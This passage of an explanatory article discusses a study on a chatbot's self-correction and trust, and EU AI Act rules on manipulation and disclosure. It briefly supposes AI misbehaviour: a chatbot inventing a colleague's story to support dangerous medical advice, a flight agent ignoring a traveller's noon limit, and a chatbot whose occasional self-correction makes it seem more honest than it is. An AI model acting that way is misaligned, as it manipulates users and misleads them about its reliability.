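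All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the web page. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that it had reinforced their trust.

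Drew made a mistake in every group, and the study compared ratings only after the correction. It therefore shows that self-correction was better for Drew's reputation than a correction from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that self-correction restored all the trust Drew had lost.

People did learn from the self-correction that Drew can revise a claim. But the researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction, and participants couldn't know how many other mistakes Drew would miss. In a single conversation, a chatbot that catches one error in ten would look just as honest as one that catches nine. The same problem would arise if the flight agent apologised for losing the noon limit. The apology would help the traveller if it identified step 3 as the cause, and would help more if the agent then stopped buying late flights.

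Sen and Lee also found that people who felt more connected to Drew changed their belief more, but only when Drew corrected itself. Designers who want to build rapport for this reason also have reason to be careful, because rapport that makes a correction more convincing may also make the original mistake more convincing, though the study did not test this.

### Rules on manipulation and disclosure

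The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems in general, so its rules don't depend on whether an explanation comes from a robot, a chatbot or a risk program. Since February 2025, the Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A cheerful tone is very unlikely to meet all those conditions, but a chatbot that invents a colleague's story to support dangerous medical advice might come closer.

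Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that messages the nurse would normally have to disclose that it is an AI system. A wheeled delivery robot may be obvious enough without disclosure, and a risk score in a patient's file probably involves no direct interaction with the patient. Both rules are in force in December 2026.

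Neither rule requires a system's stated reasons to be faithful. Knowing that an adviser is an AI may not make people much more careful, either. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94 percent of the people who talked to a model correctly judged that it was an AI, but 69 percent of them still adopted its answer on the last question.
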